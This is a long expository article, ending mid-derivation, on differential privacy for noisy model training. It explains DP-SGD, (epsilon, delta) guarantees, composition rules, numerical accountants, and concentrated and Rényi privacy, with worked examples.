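# Geometric, concentrated and (epsilon, delta) differential privacy for noisy training

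## Noisy training and how its privacy is measured

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for computations on personal data. A computation meets it when adding or removing any one person's record barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases, and machine learning engineers have since adopted it. They add random noise to each model update during training so that no single training example has much influence on the finished model.

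Noise reduces accuracy, so it matters how much privacy a given amount provides. The standard measure is a pair of numbers, epsilon and delta. Alternatives include concentrated and Rényi differential privacy, Gaussian differential privacy, and a loose group of measures based on distances. Researchers use "geometric differential privacy" in several senses, and the abbreviation GDP in work on training usually means Gaussian differential privacy. All these measures are based on comparing two probability distributions over trained models, one for training with a given example and one for training without it.

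### Why a trained model can reveal its data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Ideally, the parameters would encode only general patterns. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* gives the example of a medical model whose parameters should encode that smokers are more prone to heart disease, but not that Jane Smith has it. Ordinary training does not enforce this distinction. If Jane Smith's record is unusual, training may fit it individually, and the model's predictions on her record will then differ from those of a model trained without it.

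An attacker can exploit that gap through a membership inference attack, which uses a model's predictions on a record to judge whether the record was in the training set. If the model was trained only on patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. In a more serious attack, someone can recover the training data itself by guessing candidate records until one gives a strong membership signal. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, cite work from 2021 and 2022 in which researchers extracted training text from a large language model and reconstructed training images from a classifier.

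Good performance on new data does not ensure privacy, because generalisation is an average over many records, while privacy has to hold for each person, including outliers. Removing names has also failed in the past. Researchers re-identified people in the film ratings that Netflix released for a competition by matching them with ratings the same people had posted publicly. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, list similar failures with search logs and genetic studies. Such failures are hard to foresee because nobody can list everything an attacker might already know.

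Differential privacy avoids the guesswork by assuming a very strong attacker. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who knows the full training procedure, has the model's parameters, and may control some or even all of the other training data. Their method is now the usual way to train neural networks with a privacy guarantee.

### One step of DP-SGD

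The method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, ordinary stochastic gradient descent draws a random batch of examples and computes their gradients. An example's gradient is the direction of parameter change that would raise the error on that example fastest. The algorithm averages the gradients and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. DP-SGD follows the same steps but limits each example's contribution and adds noise to obscure it.

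The step begins with the draw. Each of the N training examples enters the batch independently with probability q, the sampling rate, so the batch size varies around an average of B = qN. The program then computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and clips it. If the gradient is longer than a fixed clipping norm C, the program shrinks it to length C without changing its direction; otherwise it leaves the gradient alone. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.4 passes unchanged. Next the program sums the clipped gradients and adds to each coordinate of the sum an independent draw of Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation sigma × C. Finally it divides by B and updates the model:

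new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / B

Without clipping, the noise would not guarantee privacy, because raw gradients have no size limit known in advance and one unusual example could outweigh any fixed amount of noise. Clipping each example's gradient ensures that adding or removing an example changes the sum by at most C. Many ordinary training runs also clip, but they usually clip the averaged gradient, which one example with a large gradient can still dominate.

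The noise multiplier, sigma, is therefore the ratio of the noise to the largest contribution one example can make. Details peculiar to Jane Smith affect only one clipped gradient, but a pattern common to thousands of examples pushes thousands of clipped gradients in the same direction, and their sum can be much larger than the noise.

Abadi and colleagues considered but rejected protecting only the finished parameters. Nobody generally has a useful bound on how far one example can shift the result of a long training run, and noise scaled to the worst case would ruin the model. Adding noise at every step also extends the guarantee to every intermediate model, as ICLR Blogposts' *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training* explains. The guarantee covers anything engineers later compute from the noisy updates, too. De and colleagues, for example, average the parameters over the course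 of training, which improves accuracy without weakening the guarantee.

### Neighbouring datasets and the noise schedule

Two training sets are neighbouring if they differ in one protected unit, which may be a single example or everything one user contributed. If a patient has forty records in a hospital's dataset, example-level protection limits the influence of each record separately, while user-level protection limits the influence of all forty together. User-level protection is stronger but may be harder to achieve.

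Researchers also define a difference of one unit in different ways. Abadi and colleagues count two sets of labelled images as neighbours if one set contains a single image and its label that the other lacks. Dong and colleagues keep the size of the dataset fixed and replace one record with another. Removing an example moves the clipped sum by at most C, but replacing one can move it by as much as 2C, because it takes away one vector of length up to C and adds another that may point the opposite way.

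Once the neighbouring relation is fixed, standard analyses compute the privacy guarantee from the noise schedule alone, which consists of the number of steps and the noise multiplier and sampling rate at each step. The guarantee does not depend on the model's architecture, the learning rate or the content of the data. It does not depend on C either, because the noise grows in proportion to C, so engineers tune C for accuracy alone.

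### The privacy loss

Researchers call a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output a mechanism; here the mechanism M is usually a whole training run. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets. Because of the noise, M(D) and M(D′) are probability distributions over possible models, and a given model could have come from either. The privacy loss of an output y is the logarithm of how much likelier y is under D than under D′:

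loss(y) = ln( P[M(D) = y] / P[M(D′) = y] )

For continuous outputs, the ratio is between probability densities. If y came from M(D), a positive loss is evidence for the true dataset D, a negative loss is misleading evidence for D′, and a loss of zero means that y fits both datasets equally well. The loss is random because y is, and its distribution describes how much evidence an attacker is likely to get.

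For a single release with Gaussian noise, the distribution has a simple form. Let the noise have standard deviation s, and let the exact values on the two datasets be m and m′. The output distributions are then two bell curves of equal width with different centres. In the logarithm of the ratio of their densities, the terms in y² cancel, which leaves

loss(y) = (m − m′)(2y − m − m′) / (2s²)

This is a straight line in y, and a linear function of a normal variable is normal, so the loss is normal. Its mean is (m − m′)²/(2s²) and its variance is twice that. Steinke (2022) works through the algebra in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. The largest possible distance between m and m′ is the sensitivity of the release. If mu is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise, then in the worst case the loss is normal with mean mu²/2 and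 variance mu².

Balle and Wang (2018) explain in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that the result holds in any number of dimensions. Only the distance between the two centres matters, because the noise at right angles to the line between them is the same under both datasets and so doesn't help tell them apart. A model with a billion parameters receives far more noise in total than one with a thousand, but it receives no more along that line, which is the direction in which noise hides Jane Smith.

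In one full-batch step with sigma = 2, where neighbours differ by adding or removing one example, the sensitivity is C and the noise has standard deviation 2C, so mu = 0.5. The privacy loss is then normally distributed with mean 0.125 and standard deviation 0.5, and about 40 percent of outputs are evidence for the wrong dataset. Because a normal distribution has no upper limit, in very rare cases an output will be overwhelming evidence for the right dataset. More noise makes these cases rarer but cannot rule them out.

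A training run consists of many releases. The privacy losses of independent releases add up, and for Gaussian releases the total is again normal, with the means and variances summed. Training steps are not independent, since each starts from the parameters that earlier steps produced, but the bound that Abadi and colleagues prove on the total loss allows for this. When batches are sampled at random, so that an example enters each one only with probability q, the attacker has to distinguish plain noise from a mixture that is plain noise with probability 1 − q and shifted noise with probability q. The added uncertainty improves privacy, but the loss is no longer normal, and researchers compute its total over thousands of steps with a program called an accountant.

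Every measure of privacy for noisy training summarises either the distribution of the privacy loss or the pair of output distributions it is computed from. Pure differential privacy, the original form from 2006, caps the largest loss. Rényi and concentrated measures bound averages of exponentials of the loss, Gaussian differential privacy compares the pair of output distributions with a pair of Gaussian distributions, and geometric measures use distances between records or between outputs. Steinke considers a cap on the average loss a poor measure because the average responds too weakly to rare but severe privacy failures, and a limit strict enough to exclude bad mechanisms also excludes good ones. The largest loss responds too strongly to rare outcomes, and is infinite for any Gaussian release, however much noise is added.

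### Epsilon and delta

The standard definition is a compromise with two parameters. A mechanism M is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^epsilon × P[M(D′) ∈ E] + delta

Either dataset can be D, so the bound holds in both directions. For example, E could be the set of all models that predict heart disease for Jane Smith with more than 90 percent confidence. With epsilon = 1 and a negligible delta, adding her record to the training set can raise or lower the probability of getting such a model by a factor of at most about 2.7. Smaller values of either parameter mean stronger protection.

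Delta is an allowance for outputs whose loss exceeds epsilon. Many accounts describe it as the probability of such an output, which is a loose reading. Keeping that probability below delta is enough to secure the guarantee, but it is not necessary. Steinke derives the exact requirement, which is that delta be at least the average of

max(0, 1 − e^(epsilon − loss))

so that a loss just above epsilon counts for almost nothing and only a very large one counts in full. In the example with sigma = 2, the loss exceeds 1 in about 4 percent of outputs, yet the smallest valid delta at epsilon = 1 is about 0.0068. Anyone who took that delta for the chance of a loss above epsilon would underestimate it almost sixfold.

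These numbers also depend on the neighbouring relation. By Steinke's general conversion, a mechanism that is (epsilon, delta)-private when neighbours differ by an addition or removal is (2 × epsilon, (1 + e^epsilon) × delta)-private when they differ by a replacement. The same training run may therefore have a reported epsilon of 4 under addition or removal and 8 under replacement.

### The privacy profile and the trade-off curve

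No mechanism has just one epsilon and one delta. A larger epsilon leaves fewer outputs for delta to cover, so each mechanism satisfies a continuum of pairs at once. The privacy profile is the function that gives the smallest valid delta for every epsilon. For a Gaussian release, Balle and Wang prove an exact formula, in which Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t:

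delta(epsilon) = Φ(mu/2 − epsilon/mu) − e^epsilon × Φ(−mu/2 − epsilon/mu)

With mu = 0.5, the smallest delta is about 0.20 at epsilon = 0, 0.052 at epsilon = 0.5, 0.0068 at epsilon = 1 and 0.0000094 at epsilon = 2. All four pairs hold for the same release, so quoting only one leaves out most of the profile.

The trade-off curve describes the same protection in terms of an attacker's errors. Dong and colleagues imagine an attacker who sees the output and must decide whether a person, Alice, is in the data. The attacker can say she is when she is not (a false positive) or say she is not when she is (a false negative). A test that requires stronger evidence of membership produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. For each false positive rate, the curve gives the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach. A higher curve means better privacy, and if the output reveals nothing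 about whether Alice is in the data, the two rates add up to 1.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible test is a threshold on the privacy loss, so an attacker who knows the loss can ignore the rest of the output. For a Gaussian release, the loss, always taken as evidence for the same dataset, is normal with variance mu² under both hypotheses. Its mean is mu²/2 if that dataset was used and −mu²/2 if the other was. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) defines Gaussian differential privacy by this pair of normal distributions. In the example with mu = 0.5, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1 percent will miss at least 96.6 percent of members, and one who accepts 10 percent will miss at least 78.3 percent.

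The profile and the curve contain the same information. Each valid pair of epsilon and delta puts a floor under the attacker's errors:

false negative rate ≥ 1 − delta − e^epsilon × false positive rate

A matching inequality holds with the two error rates exchanged. Each floor is a straight line when plotted against the false positive rate, and the trade-off curve at each point is the highest floor from any pair. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, restate the theorem of Dong and colleagues that makes this precise. A single line touches the curve at one point and lies below it elsewhere. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the pair (1, 0.0068) gives the correct guarantee that the attacker misses at least 96.6 percent of members. At 10 percent, it guarantees only 72.1 percent, when the true figure is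 78.3 percent.

Either function is enough to determine what an attacker can infer from the output about one protected unit, but papers seldom print them. Gomez and colleagues consider a full report ideal but impractical, and papers usually publish a single (epsilon, delta) pair. The debate over which measure to use is largely about which one or two numbers lose the least information when they replace the whole curve.

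### Two noise schedules for comparison

Privacy measures are easiest to compare on a fixed noise schedule. Schedule A is a textbook case in which every step uses every example. Without random sampling, the privacy loss stays exactly normally distributed, and most results can be derived by hand. De and colleagues used Schedule B to train a 40-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small labelled pictures, and the model classified 81.4 percent of the test images correctly.

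| | Schedule A | Schedule B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier (sigma) | 10 | 9.4 |
| Sampling rate (q) | 1 (full batch) | 2^14/50,000, about 0.33 |
| Steps | 100 | 2,000 |
| Neighbouring datasets | add or remove one example | add or remove one example |
| Average number of batches containing a given example | 100 | about 655 |

The noise in schedule B is 9.4 times the largest contribution of any one image. But an average batch holds 16,384 images, and if all their clipped gradients had full length and pointed the same way, their sum would be about 1,700 times the noise. Large batches are a main reason the model could learn anything under so much noise. On a smaller network, De and colleagues found that accuracy under a fixed privacy guarantee kept improving as they raised the batch size from 256 to 16,384.

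Schedule B is a slightly idealised version of what De and colleagues ran. The accounting treats each batch as an independent random draw, known as Poisson sampling, and Gomez and colleagues make the same assumption in their analysis. The actual program shuffled the images and went through them in order, so each appeared once per pass. This mismatch is common in research on DP-SGD because most training software shuffles, and in 2022 De and colleagues described tight accounting for shuffled batches as an open problem. They also tuned their settings on the same dataset without counting that search in the privacy guarantee. Privacy figures for schedule B are therefore exact for the schedule as written, but only approximate for the classifier they trained.

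## The case for epsilon and delta

One argument for reporting an epsilon and a delta is that they limit how much training on a person's record can raise the chance of any consequence of releasing the model, including a decision that someone else makes with it. Suppose an insurer uses a hospital's published model to set premiums, and Jane Smith would face a 1 percent chance of a higher premium if the hospital trained without her record. With epsilon = 1, training on her record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 percent, plus delta. The hospital does not need to know how the insurer will use the model. Readers of a Rényi or concentrated guarantee have to convert it, usually to an epsilon and a delta, before they can make a statement like this.

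The pair also has an exact worst case, which is a program whose input is whether the hospital used Jane Smith's record. With probability delta, the program outputs the right answer and marks it as certain. Otherwise it gives the right answer with probability e^epsilon/(1 + e^epsilon), which is 73 percent at epsilon = 1, and the wrong answer the rest of the time. Peter Kairouz, Sewoong Oh and Pramod Viswanath proved that anyone can use this program's output to simulate any (epsilon, delta)-private mechanism on the two datasets, with and without her record. An attacker therefore never learns more about her membership from the real mechanism than from the program. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015) gives an elementary proof.

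Delta also allows for mechanisms that sometimes fail outright. Suppose that at each of the 2,000 steps of schedule B there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a hardware fault leaves out the noise. The privacy loss is then infinite with a small probability, which makes every Rényi divergence of order above 1 infinite. An (epsilon, delta) guarantee is still possible because delta can cover the chance of at least one fault, which is about two in a million. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) treat such cases this way in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, setting aside the total probability of an infinite loss and analysing the remaining losses as usual.

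Less dramatic failures occur in real training methods. DP-SGD-JL, a faster variant of DP-SGD, estimates each gradient's length from random projections, so it sometimes clips one too little. *Connect the Dots* (Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues, 2022) cites it as a mechanism whose privacy loss has unbounded moments. So Rényi methods, including the moments accountant that Abadi and colleagues introduced with DP-SGD, cannot analyse a sequence of such steps, but (epsilon, delta) accounting can.

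### Why early accounting was loose

Privacy guarantees have to hold across repeated releases. Steinke gives the example of an employer who can see how many staff are receiving cancer treatment. The count alone reveals little about anyone, but if it rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is receiving treatment. Noisy training is an extreme case, with thousands of releases computed from the same examples. For years, the available rules for combining (epsilon, delta) guarantees gave very weak overall guarantees over so many steps, which was a large part of the motivation for other measures.

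The simplest rule is basic composition. If each of k steps is (epsilon, delta)-private, the whole sequence satisfies

total epsilon = k × epsilon, total delta = k × delta

For pure differential privacy, where delta is zero, nobody can improve on this rule. Steinke shows why with k counts, each protected by noise from the Laplace distribution. The losses add up to the full k × epsilon when every noise value has the sign that favours the attacker. That happens with probability 2^-k, which for 100 counts is less than one in 10^30. Basic composition allows for this case in full, however improbable.

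In most runs the losses partly cancel, since some steps give evidence for the right dataset and others for the wrong one. Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove the advanced composition theorem. The analyst chooses an extra allowance delta′ for improbable runs, and the sequence then satisfies

total epsilon = epsilon × √(2k × ln(1/delta′)) + k × epsilon × (e^epsilon − 1)

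total delta = k × delta + delta′

The first term covers random variation in the summed loss, which grows with the square root of the number of steps, k. The second covers the steady drift towards the right dataset, which grows in proportion to k but is small when epsilon is small. For 10,000 steps with epsilon = 0.01 and delta = 0, basic composition gives a total epsilon of 100, while advanced composition gives about 5.8 with delta′ = 10^-5.

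The improvement depends on each step having a very small epsilon. In schedule A, which has 100 full-batch steps with sigma = 10, Balle and Wang's exact formula gives each step an epsilon of about 0.447 at delta = 10^-7. The rules then produce these totals:

| Method for schedule A | Total epsilon at delta = 10^-5 |
|---|---|
| Basic composition | 44.7 |
| Advanced composition, with the best choice of delta′ | 48.9 |
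| Best possible rule for identical pairs | 28.5 |
| Exact privacy profile of the whole run | 4.38 |

Advanced composition does worse than basic composition here because an epsilon of 0.45 makes the drift term large. Both results are useless as promises to a patient, since e^44.7 is more than 10^19. The total loss of schedule A is normal, so the exact profile is easy to calculate, and it limits the factor to about 80.

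The third row uses a formula by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath for k mechanisms that all have the same pair. No rule that uses only the pairs can give a tighter bound. In Murtagh and Vadhan's calculations, the formula reduces epsilon by 30 to 40 percent compared with advanced composition. They extend it to steps with different pairs, but the formula then sums over every subset of the steps, and 100 steps have more than 10^30 subsets.

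Murtagh and Vadhan prove that computing the optimal total is #P-complete, even when every delta is zero. This makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. They also give an algorithm that approximates the answer to any chosen accuracy, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps. Neither result helps much with schedule A. Its steps are identical, so the optimal rule is already easy to compute, and the answer is still more than six times too high.

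### Numerical accountants

The remaining error arises because the composition rules take a single (epsilon, delta) pair as input for each step. A Gaussian step satisfies a whole curve of pairs, so the analyst has to pick one, and Gopi and colleagues point out that any choice gives a suboptimal total. The rule must then allow for the worst mechanism that satisfies that pair, which is the program that sometimes reveals the answer outright, although no step of DP-SGD behaves like that. Numerical accountants avoid this problem by keeping the full distribution of the privacy loss until the end.

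Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, did this for DP-SGD with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), a standard algorithm from signal processing. They first reduce a training step to a single number t, measured in units of the clipping norm, so that the attacker has to tell plain noise from the mixture in which the noise is shifted by 1 with probability q. The loss, taken as evidence that the example is present, is

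loss(t) = ln(1 − q + q × e^((2t − 1)/(2 × sigma²)))

In schedule B, a typical step has a privacy loss of about 0.035, positive or negative, and the accountant has to compute the distribution of the sum of 2,000 such losses.

The program first converts the continuous loss distribution into a discrete one. It chooses a range from −L to L, places n evenly spaced points on it and records how probable the loss is near each point.

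The program then adds up the losses over all the steps. To find the probability that two losses add up to 0.1, it must add the probabilities of every pair of values with that total. This operation is a convolution. Computing it directly takes about n² multiplications for each added step, which is far too slow for a million points. The FFT transforms the list so that convolution becomes entry-by-entry multiplication. The program raises each entry to the 2,000th power and converts the result back.

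The last step is to read off delta. For a chosen epsilon, the program goes through every total loss s above epsilon and computes

delta(epsilon) = sum of (1 − e^(epsilon − s)) × probability of s

This is the exact requirement from Steinke's derivation, applied to the whole run. The program repeats the calculation with the two datasets swapped and keeps the larger delta. If an engineer has fixed delta instead of epsilon, the program searches for the matching epsilon.

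The computed delta is accurate only if the grid covers a wide enough range with enough points. Koskela and colleagues tested 10,000 steps with q = 0.01 and sigma = 1.5 at epsilon = 1. With a wide range and millions of points, delta settled at 0.0496. When they cut the range off at L = 2, the program returned 0.0422 because it had discarded some of the largest losses. Underestimating delta is dangerous because it makes training look more private than it is. Their 2019 paper bounds the error from cutting off the range but only estimates the error from the grid, so its output is a very accurate approximation without a complete proof.

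Later work supplied the proof. *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues, 2020) derived strict upper and lower bounds for the randomly sampled Gaussian steps of DP-SGD. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) extended the method to runs whose steps differ, with an error analysis covering all the algorithm's settings.

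Gopi and colleagues made the calculation much faster. Moving each loss to a grid point introduces a small error, and over k steps these errors could add up to k times the grid spacing. They shift the discrete distribution so that its average matches the true average. The errors then tend to cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of k. For 10,000 steps this permits a grid about 100 times coarser. The user chooses two tolerances, a for epsilon and b for delta, and the program guarantees that

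computed delta(epsilon + a) − b ≤ true delta(epsilon) ≤ computed delta(epsilon − a) + b

They checked the program on full-batch training, where an exact formula exists, and the true curve lay between the two bounds. The analysis ignores rounding in the computer's arithmetic, so their software accepts only values of delta above 10^-10.

Doroshenko and colleagues wanted an estimate of delta that could be too high but never too low. Delta is a convex function of e^epsilon, so a straight line between two points on its curve never falls below the curve. Their program calculates delta exactly at the grid points and joins them with straight lines. The resulting estimate never understates delta, even after convolution, and they prove that no other safe estimate on the same grid is lower at any point. In a test with sigma = 1 and q = 0.01, the program gave results comparable to those of Google's earlier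 accountant while using a grid 67 times coarser and running about 300 times faster.

These programs need a schedule fixed in advance. The gradients may depend on earlier parameters, as they always do in training, but engineers may not change the noise in response to what they see during the run. In 2022 Doroshenko and colleagues described tight accounting for such changes as an open problem, and noted that Rényi methods could handle them, though loosely. The programs are otherwise flexible because they need only the distribution of the privacy loss. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) uses the accountant of Gopi and colleagues for a wider family of noise distributions. *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* (2026) extends FFT accounting, with certified upper and lower bounds, to systems where people randomise their own data and a shuffler mixes their reports.

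Defenders of (epsilon, delta)-privacy argue that the looseness came from the composition rules and gives no reason to abandon the definition. The totals of 44.7 and 4.38 for schedule A are both correct under that definition, and they differ only because the steps were added up differently.

An accountant of this kind adds privacy losses, not epsilons or deltas, and the pair appears only in the final report. Critics can raise this as an objection, but a good format for reporting does not have to be a good format for calculation. The practical difficulty is that when a hospital trains two models on the same patients and publishes only one pair for each, an outsider who wants the combined guarantee has to go back to the composition rules. Publishing the noise schedules as well solves this problem and lets readers recover the rest of each privacy profile, which a single pair leaves out, as a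 post on the blog Ted is writing things illustrates.

### How recent practice states its guarantees

Much of the case for epsilon and delta is that they are already widely used. Google Research's *Making ML models differentially private* describes a model's guarantee as a tuple of epsilon and delta, and notes that careless reporting makes methods hard to compare. It summarises *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide that proposes specific practices for stating guarantees. Ponomareva and colleagues consider consistent and full reporting critical for both researchers and practitioners. They also see some value in training with even a weak guarantee, provided it is finite.

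Government guidance deals with the same problem from the buyer's side. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025, partly to fulfil a 2023 executive order on AI. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that its product makes re-identification impossible, a claim that buyers had no standard way to judge. In response, the guidelines arrange the relevant factors in a pyramid. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, the privacy parameters such as epsilon and delta are at the top, and the other parts include the unit of privacy, the trust model, security and data collection. Each layer depends on those below it, so a small epsilon offers little protection if an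 intruder can copy the raw records from the server.

A language model from Google shows what a fairly complete statement looks like. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with one billion parameters that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start, rather than adding privacy only in a later fine-tuning stage. At its release it was the largest open-weight language model trained in this way. The team reports the following:

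| Item | VaultGemma |
|---|---|
| Epsilon | at most 2.0 |
| Delta | at most 1.1 × 10^-10 |
| Protected unit | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Neighbouring datasets | one sequence "zeroed out" |
| Noise multiplier | about 0.614 |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Average batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Accountant | Google's library, with the method of Doroshenko and colleagues |

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Zeroing out a sequence means the neighbouring dataset keeps a place for it, but the sequence contributes nothing to training. At epsilon = 2, the factor e^epsilon is about 7.4.

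The training program also came close to the random sampling that the accounting assumes, unlike the shuffled batches of De and colleagues. It drew each batch at random, then padded small batches and truncated large ones to a fixed size. Padding made up less than 2 percent of the total batch size.

Epsilon and delta apply to each training sequence. The team packed documents into sequences of equal length, so one sequence may hold several short documents, and a long document may span several sequences. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. A person whose medical history appears on many web pages therefore has weaker protection than epsilon = 2 suggests. The guarantee also excludes the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because it came from earlier Gemma models and is not private.

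*VaultGemma* does not list the sampling rate, but readers can estimate it from the dataset's 13 trillion tokens, which would fill about 12.7 billion sequences. An average batch would then contain about one in every 24,500 sequences, and each sequence would enter about four batches over the run. Because each sequence is used so rarely, training can reach an epsilon of 2 even with noise smaller than a single sequence's largest possible contribution. With the exact number of sequences, another researcher could recompute the guarantee at any delta or convert it to a different measure.

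## The case for concentrated and Rényi privacy

An (epsilon, delta) guarantee does not specify how bad the rare failures are. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, compares two mechanisms that both keep the privacy loss below epsilon with probability 1 − delta. In the first, protection weakens gradually. The loss is a little above epsilon with probability delta/2, further above it with probability delta/4, and so on, and the attacker always has some doubt left. With probability delta, the second reveals for certain whether the hospital used Jane Smith's record. The same (epsilon, delta) pair describes both mechanisms, so it understates the protection from Gaussian noise, which only fails gradually.

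Concentrated and Rényi privacy limit the whole upper tail of the privacy loss, so larger losses have smaller permitted probabilities. They do this by bounding averages of exponentials of the loss. These bounds are easy to combine over thousands of steps, so the two definitions became the standard tools for DP-SGD before numerical accountants matured.

### From concentrated to Rényi privacy

Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, started from a feature of the advanced composition theorem. The theorem holds for every choice of delta′ at once, so it already describes a tail: the summed loss stays near its mean, and large deviations become rare as quickly as they do under a bell curve. They turned this behaviour into a definition. A mechanism satisfies concentrated differential privacy if its mean privacy loss stays below a stated limit and the loss also satisfies,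 for every real number t,

average of e^(t × (loss − mean loss)) ≤ e^(t² × tau²/2)

The right-hand side is the exact value for a normal variable with standard deviation tau. A variable that meets the condition is subgaussian, which means its tails are no heavier than that normal variable's. The loss then exceeds its mean by 2 × tau with probability at most 14 percent, and by 5 × tau with probability at most about 4 in a million.

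Dwork and Rothblum wanted better accuracy. An (epsilon, delta) analysis keeps the total loss of many releases small by setting a very strict limit on each one, even though a moderate loss on a single release may be acceptable. Under the new definition, Gaussian noise can be smaller by a factor of about √ln(1/delta), which is 3.4 at delta = 10^-5. Part of this gain comes from a weaker guarantee. They point out that when tau equals epsilon, the loss may exceed epsilon quite often, whereas an (epsilon, delta) guarantee allows that only with probability delta. However, their definition limits the mean loss, which an (epsilon, delta) guarantee does not. They also halved the drift term in the advanced composition theorem, closing a gap that had been open since 2010.

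The definition had a flaw. Anything computed from a private output should be at least as private as the output, and Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, found a counterexample in which processing the output breaks the stated guarantee. The damage is never more than a constant factor, but they preferred a definition without it. Their version, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), uses a family of distances between distributions that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. The Rényi divergence has a parameter alpha, its order, and in terms of the privacy loss it is

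divergence(alpha) = ln( average of e^((alpha − 1) × loss) ) / (alpha − 1)

A mechanism is rho-zCDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every order alpha above 1,

divergence(alpha) ≤ rho × alpha

The privacy loss then behaves, at worst, roughly like a normal variable with mean rho and variance 2 × rho. Rho limits both the mean and the tail, and processing the output can never raise it.

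A year later Mironov dropped the requirement that the bound hold at every order. A mechanism satisfies Rényi differential privacy of order alpha, with bound gamma, if divergence(alpha) ≤ gamma. In practice analysts compute gamma at many orders and keep the list, which Mironov calls a budget curve. A mechanism satisfies rho-zCDP if its budget curve lies on or below the line rho × alpha.

All of these definitions exclude mechanisms that can fail completely. That rules out many propose-test-release algorithms, which first run a private test of whether the data are safe for a low-noise release and then make the release. The test is occasionally wrong, and the privacy loss can then be infinite. Excluding such mechanisms can increase the amount of data needed. Bun and Steinke prove that an accurate histogram over k categories needs data from a number of people that grows with √(ln k) under zCDP,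 while (epsilon, delta)-privacy permits methods whose requirement does not grow with k. They offer a compromise, approximate zCDP, which allows complete failure with probability delta and applies the zCDP bound the rest of the time. The exclusion does not affect ordinary DP-SGD, because Gaussian noise never produces an infinite loss.

### The order as a choice of average

The order has a plain meaning. e^loss is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an output shifts an attacker's odds that the hospital used one dataset and not its neighbour. Rearranging the definition gives

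e^divergence(alpha) = ( average of ratio^(alpha − 1) )^(1/(alpha − 1))

This is an average of the likelihood ratio, and alpha determines which kind. The privacy blogger Ted, in *Averaging risk*, illustrates it with an invented mechanism that multiplies the attacker's odds by 150 in 30 percent of cases and by smaller factors otherwise:

| Order alpha | Kind of average | Average factor in Ted's example |
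|---|---|---|
| Approaching 1 | Geometric mean | about 30 |
| 2 | Arithmetic mean | 68.5 |
| 3 | Quadratic mean | 90.4 |
| Infinity | Maximum | 150 |

Higher orders give more weight to the outputs with the largest privacy loss, so the divergence never falls as alpha rises. Rényi privacy bounds the mean privacy loss as alpha approaches 1 and the largest loss, which pure differential privacy caps, as alpha approaches infinity. Zero-concentrated privacy removes the choice of order by bounding the divergence at every order above 1, with a bound that grows in proportion to alpha.

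### Gaussian noise and long training runs

Bun and Steinke chose a straight line because it fits Gaussian noise exactly. Take a release with sensitivity Delta and noise of standard deviation s, and let mu = Delta/s. In the worst case its privacy loss is normal with mean mu²/2 and variance mu², as in Steinke's derivation. For a normal variable with mean m and variance v, the average of e^(t × variable) is e^(t × m + t² × v/2). Setting t = alpha − 1 gives an exponent of

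(alpha − 1) × mu²/2 + (alpha − 1)² × mu²/2 = (alpha − 1) × alpha × mu²/2

Taking the logarithm and dividing by alpha − 1 leaves

divergence(alpha) = alpha × mu²/2 = alpha × Delta²/(2s²)

The release is therefore rho-zCDP with rho = Delta²/(2s²), and the bound is exact at every order. For a full-batch step of DP-SGD, where Delta = C and s = sigma × C, rho is 1/(2 × sigma²). In the earlier example, sigma = 2, so rho is 0.125 and the average likelihood ratio is 1.28 at order 2, 3.5 at order 10 and 55 at order 32.

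The measures also add up. The total loss of two independent releases is the sum of their losses, so e^((alpha − 1) × total loss) is a product of two factors, and the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

total divergence(alpha) = first divergence(alpha) + second divergence(alpha)

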